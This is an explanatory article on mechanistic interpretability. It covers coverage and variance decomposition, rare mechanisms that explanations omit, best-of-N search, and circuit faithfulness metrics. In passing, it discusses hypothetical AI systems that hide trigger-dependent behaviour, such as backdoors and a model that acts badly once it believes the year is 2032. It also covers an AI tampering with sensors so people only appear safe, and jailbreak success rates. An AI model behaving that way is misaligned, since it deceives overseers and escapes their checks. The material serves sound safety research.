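# Explaining most of a model's behaviour with a few mechanisms, and what the omitted rare ones imply

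## What does it mean to explain most of a model's behaviour with a few mechanisms?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a score for every possible next word, through a long chain of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts using many examples. Developers choose the procedure but not the computation that results, and no one can understand that computation just by reading the list of weights. So researchers look for a shorter description, in terms of a few parts of the network that together produce some behaviour of interest.

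These accounts are usually partial. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists incompleteness first among the limitations of mechanistic analysis, because researchers can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A partial account may still reproduce nearly all of the variation in the behaviour on the inputs researchers used to fit it. That fit doesn't establish what the missing part can do on other inputs, a question that is hard even to pose without a way to measure "nearly all".

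Some behaviours can be measured by a single number, such as the score a chatbot gives to refusing a request. We write f for the model together with this measurement, so f(x) is the number for input x. The distribution D describes the possible inputs and how often each occurs. The D that matters most here is the training distribution, the inputs on which developers trained the model and researchers fitted their explanation. The variance of f over D, the average squared distance of f(x) from its mean E[f], measures how much there is to explain.

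A network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Researchers call a pattern of activations a feature if it tracks a recognisable property of the input, such as whether a request mentions a weapon, and they often use the word for the property too. A mechanism is a part of the computation that turns some feature of the input, or of earlier activations, into an effect on the output. For example, one mechanism might raise the refusal score whenever the weapon feature is active. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" more broadly, for the whole organisation of activations and transformations behind a behaviour, but the narrower sense is more useful for asking how many mechanisms a behaviour has and which can be left out. An explanation is a stated set of mechanisms, with their links, that someone claims produces a given behaviour on a given distribution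 of inputs. When that set is given as a subset of the network's components and connections, researchers call it a circuit.

Coverage scores an explanation by how closely it reproduces f:

coverage = 1 − (mean squared error of the explanation on D) / (variance of f on D)

Coverage is the same quantity as R² in statistics. An explanation with coverage 1 matches f on every input in D. One that always gives the mean scores 0, and a bad one can score below 0. The leftover is the part of the model's behaviour that the explanation does not reproduce. On a single input, it is the difference between f(x) and the explanation's value. Many circuit studies use other scores, such as the share of the full model's task performance that the circuit keeps, and 90% on one scale need not equal 90% on another.

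### Splitting the variance

An invented example shows where coverage comes from. Suppose a chatbot's refusal score depends on two features of a request, a and b. Feature a is 1 if the request mentions a weapon and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if it asks for step-by-step instructions and 0 otherwise. Each feature is present in half of all requests, independently of the other. The score is f = 4a + 2b + 2ab. The last term is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present and is added to their separate effects.

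The mean score is 3.5. Requests that mention a weapon average 6 and the rest average 1, so the weapon feature on its own moves the score 2.5 above or below the mean. Requests for instructions average 5 and the rest average 2, which gives the second feature an effect of 1.5 either way. An explanation made of the mean and these two single-feature effects comes close to f on all four kinds of request:

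| Weapon | Instructions | f | Explanation | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| yes | no | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| no | yes | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| yes | yes | 8 | 7.5 | +0.5 |

The variance of f is 8.75. The weapon effect contributes 2.5² = 6.25 (about 71%), the instructions effect 1.5² = 2.25 (about 26%) and the leftover 0.5² = 0.25 (about 3%). An explanation with only the weapon mechanism has a coverage of about 71%, and adding the instructions mechanism raises it to about 97%.

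The same construction works for any number of features. Statisticians call it the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) traces the decomposition to Wassily Hoeffding's work of 1948 and the variance shares built on it to Ilya Sobol' in 1993. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) compute the effect of a set of features by holding those features fixed, averaging f over all the others, and subtracting the effects of every smaller set inside it. The result is a baseline, one main effect per feature, one effect per pair, one per triple, and so on up to the effect of all the features at once. With d features there are 2^d terms, so twenty features give more than a million.

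When the features are independent, each effect averages to zero and so does the product of any two different effects. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of f, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) sets out. Saying that a few mechanisms explain most of the behaviour then has a precise meaning, which is that a few of the million possible terms account for nearly all of the variance. Sobol's indices measure how much of the variance involves each feature. The first-order index counts only the feature's own effect, while the total index adds every interaction that includes the feature. For the weapon feature they are 71% and 74%, and the interaction accounts for the difference of 3 percentage points.

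The interaction's 3% share of the variance does not measure its size, since its coefficient in the formula for f is 2, the same as that of the instructions feature. The share is small because the averaging assigns part of the interaction to the single-feature effects. Mentioning a weapon adds 4 points to a request without instructions and 6 to one with them, and the main effect is the average, 5. Fumagalli and colleagues show how much such figures depend on what replaces an absent feature. If the reference point is a request with neither feature, instead of an average over D, then the score of 8 for a request with both consists of 4 points from the weapon, 2 from the instructions and 2 from the interaction. The interaction then accounts for a quarter of the score. Both figures are correct, but the 3% describes variation over D and the quarter describes one input against a fixed reference.

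These measures also need independent inputs, which *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) names as a major limitation. Suppose that weapon requests tend to be requests for instructions as well, so that the two features are both present or both absent in three quarters of cases. The formula for f stays the same, but its variance rises from 8.75 to about 12.4. Of that, 3.75 comes from the original two single-feature effects varying together. This part belongs to neither effect alone, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

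Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have components that each add their output to a shared running total (the residual stream), as Barez and colleagues describe. The state at any depth is therefore the initial encoding of the input plus the outputs of all earlier components. One can treat each output as a term in this sum and ask how much variance it accounts for. But the terms are correlated, as they usually are in real networks, because later components compute their outputs from earlier ones and all of them respond to the same text. Coverage can still be measured, since it only compares the explanation's output with the model's, but the variance usually can't be divided neatly into a percentage for each mechanism.

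### Causal, heuristic and historical explanations

Coverage measures only the agreement between two sets of outputs, so researchers intervene on the network to establish whether it produces its outputs in the way the explanation describes. For Barez and colleagues, intervention is part of what makes an analysis mechanistic. The analysis must engage with the model's internals and support claims about cause and effect, not just correlation. The basic tool is ablation, replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input to see what depends on that component.

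An explanation with high coverage can still be wrong about the effects of interventions. Suppose that researchers switch off the weapon feature inside the chatbot. The explanation with 97% coverage implies that the refusal score should fall by 5. The score actually falls by 6, from 8 to 2, on requests that ask for instructions, and by 4 on the others. The explanation's squared error is only 3% of the variance, but its predictions for this intervention are off by a sixth of the actual change in the first case and a quarter in the second.

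Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a general theory. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes explanations as intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify the network's low-level detail, and it expresses ablation-style methods and circuit analysis in one formal language. The explanation is itself a small causal model with variables such as "mentions a weapon", each corresponding to some part of the network. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of one such part with those it had on a second input, and makes the matching swap in the small model. If the explanation is right, both outputs change in the same way. An explanation of a large language model can't be expected to match it exactly, so researchers usually score the explanation by the proportion of swaps that have equivalent effects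 in both, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. That proportion measures faithfulness and, like coverage, depends on which inputs the researcher draws.

A heuristic explanation, by contrast, derives an estimate of some statistic, such as the average of f or the probability of some output, from the structure of the computation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Its central rule is to treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a link between them. Number theorists often reason this way. A number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so a first guess for the chance that x and x + 1 are both prime is the square of that. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even,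 so the estimate drops to zero if x is greater than 2. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can use such a first guess and revise it later.

The paper works through a similar example, a small logical circuit with three random input bits. Its last step compares the outputs of two AND gates and returns 1 if they differ. Treating every gate as independent gives each AND gate a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the chance that they differ is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 2/8, or 25%, because the two gates share an input and therefore tend to agree. The chatbot example needs the same kind of correction. The formula gives a variance of 8.75 for the refusal score if the two features are assumed to be independent, but 12.4 once their tendency to occur together is included.

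In an overview of its research, ARC places heuristic explanations between interpretability and formal proof. They resemble the explanations that interpretability researchers look for, but ARC wants to define them mathematically so that a computer could find and use them without human judgement. They also resemble formal proofs about programs, but ARC considers proof too strict a standard for neural networks. A person doesn't have to understand a heuristic explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding an explanation that humans can comprehend as a significantly higher bar than finding any explanation at all. A set of mechanisms can therefore be small compared with the network and still be far too large for a person to read.

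It is not yet clear how well the approach suits real networks. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good method of heuristic estimation should have, but knew of no method with all six. A critic who commented on ARC's overview saw little evidence that independence assumptions are the natural way to describe what networks do. Someone on ARC's side conceded much of this in reply, and called the independence-based version a reasonable best guess that ARC should not be too attached to.

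A third answer to why a model behaves as it does, and often the one people give first, is historical. On this account, the chatbot refuses weapon requests because its developers trained it to. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* calls this kind of explanation "teleological" and sets it aside because the weights screen off the training process. Once the weights are fixed, they and the input determine the output, so knowing how the weights came about adds nothing to the calculation. Some researchers do study this history by tracing a behaviour back to particular training examples, which Barez and colleagues do not generally count as mechanistic. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research has mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and that much work remains on how and why they form. But "it was trained to" does not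 distinguish a chatbot that reacts to the word "weapon" from one that responds to the purpose of the request. The two may behave alike on every training example and differently on the next input.

### Where the question comes from

The idea of explaining a behaviour by a small part of a network developed in circuit research. Around 2020, a group led by Chris Olah, working on image models, proposed that networks consist of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Later work extended this approach to language models. Barez and colleagues note that much of this research defines a behaviour by a dataset of queries, and counts a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset.

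In a 2022 ARC post on anomaly detection, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, considered a function f that varies about its mean on a training set D. He asked how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] on a new input x* comes from the reasons that explain the variance on D, and how much comes from something else. He wanted to detect inputs on which a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason.

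His question concerns a single input, whereas coverage is an average, and the two can differ even within the training distribution. In the chatbot example, the two single-feature effects cover 97% of the variance. When a request has both features, the score is 4.5 above the mean, and the two effects account for 4 of that. When a request asks for instructions but doesn't mention a weapon, the score is 1.5 below the mean, and they account for only 1, or two thirds, of that. When a request mentions a weapon but doesn't ask for instructions, they give a deviation of 1, twice the true value of 0.5.

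These gaps are harmless in the example because the leftover never exceeds half a point and D contains every possible request. Neither is true of a real model. Its training data contain a tiny fraction of the inputs it could meet, and its users may send inputs in very different proportions, a change called distribution shift. Coverage can then change even if the model and the explanation stay the same, because the mean squared error and the variance both depend on how often each input occurs in D. Coverage of 97%, or even 99.9%, is therefore a fact about the model and D together. This raises the question of whether high coverage in training justifies ignoring the leftover elsewhere.

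## How can a mechanism be negligible in training and decisive on an unusual input?

High coverage in training does not by itself justify ignoring the leftover elsewhere, because variance depends on how often a mechanism acts as well as on how strongly. Take a mechanism that adds d to the output when it is active and nothing otherwise, and suppose that it is active on a fraction p of training inputs. Its average contribution is pd. On the inputs where it acts, its contribution is (1 − p)d above that average, and on the rest it is pd below. The variance of its contribution is therefore

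p · (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) · p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

If the mechanism acts independently of everything else in the model, it adds exactly this amount to the variance of f. For small p the amount is close to pd², so a mechanism that is ten times as strong as another but acts a hundredth as often adds about the same variance.

At p = 0 the contribution vanishes, however large d is. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, discussed an extreme case, an AI system that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. In training the answer is always no, so the check never changes the output, and an explanation that omits it loses no coverage at all. In deployment the answer may one day be yes. (Coverage is equally uninformative about two mechanisms that always agree in training, since an explanation can swap one for the other at no cost.)

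### A toy model

The following model has one rare mechanism and two common ones:

f = A + B + 10·(C and D)

A and B are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. C and D are independent events that each occur on one input in 1,000, and the bracket is 1 if both occur and 0 otherwise. A backdoor, a behaviour someone plants in a model to appear only when a rare trigger is present, would be a deliberate version of the last term.

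A and B each contribute a variance of 1. C and D coincide on one input in a million, so the last term contributes about 0.000001 × 10² = 0.0001. The explanation "A + B" therefore accounts for about 99.995% of the variance. But it is wrong by 10 whenever C and D coincide, even though A + B always lies between −2 and 2.

Now suppose that C and D each become 50% likely, still independently of each other. The model and the explanation stay the same.

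| | In training | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| How often C and D coincide | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Variance from A and B | 2 | 2 |
| Variance from the omitted term | 0.0001 | 18.75 |
| Mean squared error of "A + B" | 0.0001 | 25 |
| Coverage of "A + B" | 99.995% | −20% |

The omitted term now supplies about 90% of the variance. Coverage is negative because always guessing the new mean, 2.5, would give a smaller error.

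In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that distribution shift can make rare harmful inputs much more likely, especially if someone causes the shift on purpose. Their example is jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get around a chatbot's safety training. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) add that a failure can look statistically negligible in training and still be unacceptable if it happens even once, for instance in a self-driving car.

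Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request with no adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. However, they measured outputs and did not trace the changes to particular mechanisms.

### Why testing rarely finds the combination

A researcher who suspects that C matters might switch it on in an ordinary input to see whether f changes. f will change only if the input also has D, and only one in 1,000 does. Switching C on therefore raises f by an average of just 0.01. In the variance decomposition, C's own effect accounts for about one part in 20 million of the variance of f, as does D's. About 99.8% of the omitted term's variance comes from their interaction. After the shift, switching C on raises f by 5 on average. The mechanism is then easy to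 detect, but it already affects a quarter of all inputs.

Random sampling doesn't help much either. The chance that n independent inputs all miss the combination is (1 − 0.000001)^n, which only falls to 5% when n is about 3 million. Wu and Hilton point out that if an event's probability is well below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no instance of it, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To measure probabilities as low as one in a billion, they had to run small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of input they studied.

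Knowing half of the combination would greatly shorten the search. With C switched on throughout, about 3,000 inputs give a 95% chance of seeing D too. But the researcher has to know which feature to hold on, and a model with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs of them. Longer combinations are even harder to find. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagined a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Three neurons might each detect a different detail, such as the president's name, and the bad behaviour might follow only if all three fire. If each fires independently on one input in 1,000, a 95% chance of seeing all three fire together takes about 3 billion samples, and switching on any two of the neurons still reveals almost nothing.

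These figures hold only if C and D are independent. If C and D always occurred together, the omitted term would act on one input in 1,000, coverage would be about 95%, and 3,000 random samples would probably expose it. Treating C and D as independent would then underestimate how often they coincide by a factor of 1,000.

### When is it safe to ignore the leftover?

One sufficient condition limits the shift. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in training, q(x) for its probability in use, and e(x) for the leftover on that input. If no input becomes more than k times as likely, so that q(x) ≤ k·p(x) for every x, then

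Σ q(x)e(x)² ≤ k · Σ p(x)e(x)²

If no input's probability grows by more than a factor of k, the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of k. In the toy model, C and D coincide on one input in a million before the shift and on one in four after it, so k is 250,000. The mean squared error grows by the same factor, from 0.0001 to 25. It reaches the limit because the leftover is nonzero only on the inputs whose probability grew most. If the leftover had been the same size on every input, the shift would not have changed the mean squared error.

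Statisticians use the same ratio, q(x)/p(x), to study how well a fitted curve predicts when the mix of inputs changes. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, call a uniform limit on it a "stringent condition" and also consider a weaker condition that limits only the average of the squared ratio over training inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the leftover in use is at most the square root of that average times the training error. For the toy shift, the average squared ratio is about 62,600, which gives a bound of 2.503, and the actual average size of the leftover is 2.5. The weaker condition therefore gives no more reassurance than the uniform limit about a shift like this one.

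A bound on the size of the omitted effect also suffices. If the leftover is at most M on every possible input, the mean squared error never exceeds M², whatever the shift. This is why frequent tiny effects are usually less worrying than rare large ones. Suppose we replace the toy model's last term with one that adds 0.02 on half of all inputs. Its variance is again 0.0001, and the explanation "A + B + 0.01" again has a coverage of 99.995%. But the explanation's error never exceeds 0.01, compared with 10 for the rare combination.

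Many tiny effects can still matter together. A million independent effects of 0.00002, each present on half of all inputs, also have a total variance of 0.0001. In training, their deviations from the mean nearly cancel. If a shift made each effect 60% likely, the average output would rise by 2, which is the most that A and B can add together.

A rare mechanism is not necessarily dangerous. ARC considers a behaviour with a billion causes, each of which accounts for a billionth of it. These causes are all ordinary, but omitting any one of them reduces coverage as little as omitting a harmful mechanism that acts just as rarely.

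For a neural network, neither k nor M is usually known. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), a statistics paper on correcting for such shifts, notes that the true ratio is typically unknown, so users must rely on an estimate.

Such an estimate is least reliable for inputs too rare to appear in the sample, which are the ones that matter here. The ratio also compounds across features, so if 100 independent features each become 10% more likely, an input with all of them becomes about 13,800 times as likely. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017), which concerns comparisons between treated and untreated groups, shows that a limit on the ratio becomes more restrictive as the number of measured variables grows. No finite k exists for an input that could not have occurred in training, such as a genuine news report from 2032.

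The size of the largest omitted effect is just as hard to establish. For a bounded output such as the probability of refusal, an explanation that stays between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1, but an error of 1 is the difference between certain refusal and certain compliance. A tighter limit has to hold for every possible input, and searching for bad inputs can only show that the largest effect is at least as big as the worst one found. Hilton explains why the search may find nothing. Cryptographic hash functions are quick to compute but hard to invert, so a model could contain a branch that acts only when the input hashes to a long string of zeros, and no practical search would find such an input.

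### How search brings out rare mechanisms

Developers can also cause the shift themselves. They often generate many candidate outputs, score each one with a second model, and keep the best. If they draw N candidates from the scoring model's training distribution, a particular candidate x can be chosen only if it is among the N, which has probability at most N·p(x). Picking the best of N is therefore a distribution shift with k no greater than N.

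If a mechanism acts on one input in a million, the probability that it acts on at least one of a million candidate inputs is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary use. Angell and colleagues note that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query will produce one a day on average if it answers a million queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) stress in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that small tests can miss such failures even if the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, because evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed models handle billions.

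Measurements on real models support the point about scale. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the top-scoring word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

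In ordinary use, the bad output is still one in a million, but a search can make it the output that developers keep. Let f in the toy model be the score and A + B the quality the developers want. Candidates with both C and D score at least 8, and all others score at most 2. A search over a million candidates therefore returns one with both C and D about 63% of the time. If the last term subtracted 10 instead, the same search would almost never return such a candidate.

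As the number of candidates grows, the winner's quality falls and then mostly recovers. With 20 candidates, the winner nearly always has A + B = 2. With a million, the winner's average A + B is about 0.97, because a candidate with C and D wins even if its A and B are poor. With ten million, the average rises to about 1.8, because the search can choose among several candidates that have C and D. This recovery depends on the rare mechanism doing no harm beyond inflating the score. If C and D themselves made an output bad, further search would only make a bad winner more likely.

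Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They describe a common pattern in which true quality first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, although their analysis also allows for it to keep improving.

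*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on how far the selected response falls short of a good one. The limit has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger set of candidates includes better ones. The second grows as √(N·ε²), where ε² is the scoring model's mean squared error on randomly drawn responses, because a larger set also includes more candidates whose scores are badly wrong. In the toy model, ε² is 0.0001, so with a million candidates the second part is 10, the full size of the omitted effect.

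They also prove that the loss can grow at this rate, by constructing cases in which the errors fall on responses that the base model rarely produces. In an experiment with grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first improved and then declined as N increased. That decline fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether the scoring model had a distinct rare mechanism or many ordinary errors.

Developers can limit search, unlike other kinds of shift. If they draw only 100 candidates in the toy model, the mean squared error on the winner is at most 0.01, but they also miss good candidates. Huang and colleagues propose a method that limits how much more likely any response can become than it was under the base model, and prove a guarantee for it that doesn't worsen as N grows. Such limits are harder to calculate when an optimiser constructs high-scoring inputs step by step instead of choosing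 among random ones.

### When the usual mechanism stops working

A rare mechanism can also determine what a system does without scoring higher than the usual one. Christiano, writing for ARC, considers an AI system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. Good actions keep people safe, while bad ones tamper with sensors so that people only appear safe. If protecting people keeps getting harder, for example because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, he expects bad actions to eventually outnumber good ones.

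Suppose that one random action in ten keeps people safe and one in a million tampers with the sensors. Among the actions that look successful, about one in 100,000 is tampering. If the task becomes so hard that only one action in a million keeps people safe, tampering accounts for half of the apparent successes. If only one in 100 million does, tampering accounts for 99%. Tampering is still just as rare among random actions, but a search that accepts any apparent success will now almost always return it.

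Better sensors make tampering rarer, but they don't remove the problem if the task keeps getting harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeatedly improving the sensors could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly.

The same post gives an analogy from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and testing whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Primes pass for every a. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a, but for a different reason involving the divisors of n − 1. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so "the number is prime" explains nearly every case in which a number always passes.

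We can add a condition that primes rarely meet by searching for a number between 10 and 10,000 that always passes the test and ends in 5. No prime qualifies, since every such number is divisible by 5. The search returns 1,105 and 2,465, both Carmichael numbers. Mathematicians can avoid this mistake with stronger tests, such as Miller–Rabin, that expose Carmichael numbers with high probability. But those tests came later, and the post's concern is that someone who had learned only the Fermat test might have no automatic way to derive them from it.

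## How are the mechanisms chosen, and what do they leave out?

The formula for the toy model listed every mechanism in advance, but researchers have to search for the mechanisms in a trained network, and how they search largely determines what they leave out. One approach keeps some of the network's own components and discards the rest. Another trains a new set of features to imitate parts of the network. Barez and colleagues also describe attempts to change the training so that the finished network is easier to take apart, for instance by forcing most of its weights to zero.

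### Finding a circuit

Circuit discovery begins with a behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. A standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The researcher also writes a version of each prompt without the crucial cue, here by changing the second "John" to a third name. The researcher then measures the behaviour with L, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

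Next, the researcher draws the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each word separately. Every component reads a running total that all earlier components have added to, so the graph connects each component to every later one. With this method of counting, *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta.

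The researcher then scores each connection by patching. This means running the model on a prompt while replacing the signal on one connection with the signal it carried on the contrasting prompt. The connection's score is the average change in L:

score of e = average over prompts q of [L(q with e patched) − L(q)]

This takes two runs of the model per connection, or about 770,000 runs to score Llama-3.2-1B on one prompt. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out that testing connections one by one scales poorly, and use a faster approximation. It multiplies the difference between a connection's two signals by the gradient, which is how fast L changes as the signal changes. Their version averages the gradient over several points between the contrasting prompt and the original. A fixed number of runs then scores every connection at once. For one prompt in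 GPT-2 Large, Wu and Barez found that a patching method took about five hours and the gradient methods took less than ten seconds.

The simplest way to build the circuit is to keep the N connections with the highest scores. The researcher ablates all the others, usually by giving them their signals from the contrasting prompts, and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = [L(circuit) − L(model on contrasting prompts)] / [L(model) − L(model on contrasting prompts)]

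A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does without the cue.

This procedure is likely to miss a mechanism like the rare combination in the toy model. C changes the output only when D is also present, so both patching and the gradient method would rank it near the bottom. Researchers often build real prompt sets by filling in a few templates with different names, which makes a miss even more likely.

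Scoring connections separately can also hide common mechanisms. If either of two connections can do a job alone, patching only one changes nothing, so both score near zero. Wu and Barez stress that the effect of patching two connections together is not the sum of their separate effects, and they partly blame this for the poor circuits that standard methods find on single prompts.

### The indirect-object circuit

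Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. They built prompts from 15 sentence templates. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for the attention heads that affected it directly, then for the heads that affected those, and so on.

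The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Many of these heads matter at only one word of the sentence, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a word position. One group of heads detects that "John" has already appeared. A second group then steers attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the name that still gets attention, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also includes two heads that make the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty when it is wrong.

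With all the other heads' activations replaced by averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's margin. The circuit omits more than the remaining 13%, because the MLPs kept running throughout the test, and the model couldn't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% therefore depends partly on the MLPs, while the 26 heads explain only how attention routes the names.

Wang and colleagues then switched off all the name movers they had found to check for others. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little to move the right name to the output had taken over. The team added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. Four behave much like the ordinary name movers, while the others follow different patterns, and one seems to track the subject of each clause. The team guesses that the backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts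 of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

The backups show why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. An earlier draft of the circuit without them would have scored well, because on ordinary prompts their contribution is small. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Remove the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model, and compare what is left:

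incompleteness = |margin of the circuit without K − margin of the model without K|

This difference should be small for every K. It was small for random K and when K was a whole group of heads, such as the name movers. But when they built K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. The sets built this way mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks, and they appear only when particular combinations of heads are disabled.

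A simpler circuit without the backups or the two opposing heads was about as faithful on average. Its margin differed from the model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Anyone choosing between the two on faithfulness alone would have picked the simpler circuit, which omits known mechanisms. Random removals showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the targeted search found failures of similar size in both.

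### How much the score depends on the test

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices researchers make when ablating a circuit, such as whether to remove whole components or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. When they retested the indirect-object circuit with other methods, some scores were above 100% or below 0%.

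| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test distinguishes word positions |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, not only outside the circuit's positions | Lower |
| Compute the average activations from more prompts | Higher |
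| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

The last change affects only the arithmetic. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The choice of baseline also changes the result. If the margin on a prompt is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit, and the model's margin on the contrasting prompt is 2, then the circuit keeps three quarters of the margin but only half of the difference that the cue makes.

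Some of these discrepancies come from a mismatch between the circuit and the test. A circuit made of connections at particular word positions should be tested by ablating connections at those positions. This test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues proposed, but it gives scores well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues find worrying. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that circuits balance size and faithfulness better when they can include a connection at one position and omit it at another.

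The method used to remove a head's contribution also changes what the circuit has to explain. Setting the head's activation to zero removes everything it contributes. Replacing the activation with an average over similar prompts removes only what varies between them and keeps what they share, such as the information that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues suggest zeroing if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averaging if it should explain only the choice between names. They see no general answer to which method is correct.

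Miller and colleagues showed that the kind of ablation used can determine which connections count as part of a circuit. They used two tiny transformers, each with a program written directly into its weights. One calculates the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but replacing its signal with one from another input changes nothing. An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods had counted such connections as part of the correct circuit and concluded that the methods missed some. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods found it perfectly.

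The scores also vary widely from prompt to prompt. The indirect-object circuit matches the model on average but not on many prompts, and a few scores reach tens of thousands of per cent. An average near 100% can therefore come from large errors in opposite directions. Coverage avoids this problem because it uses squared errors, which can't cancel.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

Wu and Barez look for a circuit that explains the model's answer to a single prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions, they found that the usual faithfulness score often fell below 0 or rose above 1. On one marketing question, the measure L was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the model on the contrasting question and 0.10 for the circuit. The circuit missed the model's value by more than the whole difference between the two questions, yet its faithfulness was 2.15. They replaced the score with normalised deviation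 faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(contrast)|, 1)

NDF penalises overshooting and undershooting equally and always lies between 0 and 1. The circuit for the marketing question scores 0.

They also changed the search, because small differences in the connection scores can determine whether a small circuit works. They generated nine paraphrases of each question and scored the connections separately for the original and each paraphrase. Of the ten resulting circuits, they kept the one that best reproduced the model's answer to the original question. With 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of those in Llama-3.2-1B, the selected circuits had an average NDF of 0.6. The standard gradient method needed about 200,000 connections, more than half of the total, to match this. In the larger Llama-3-8B, circuits of 5,000 connections achieved 0.4, which the standard method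 didn't reach even with 300,000.

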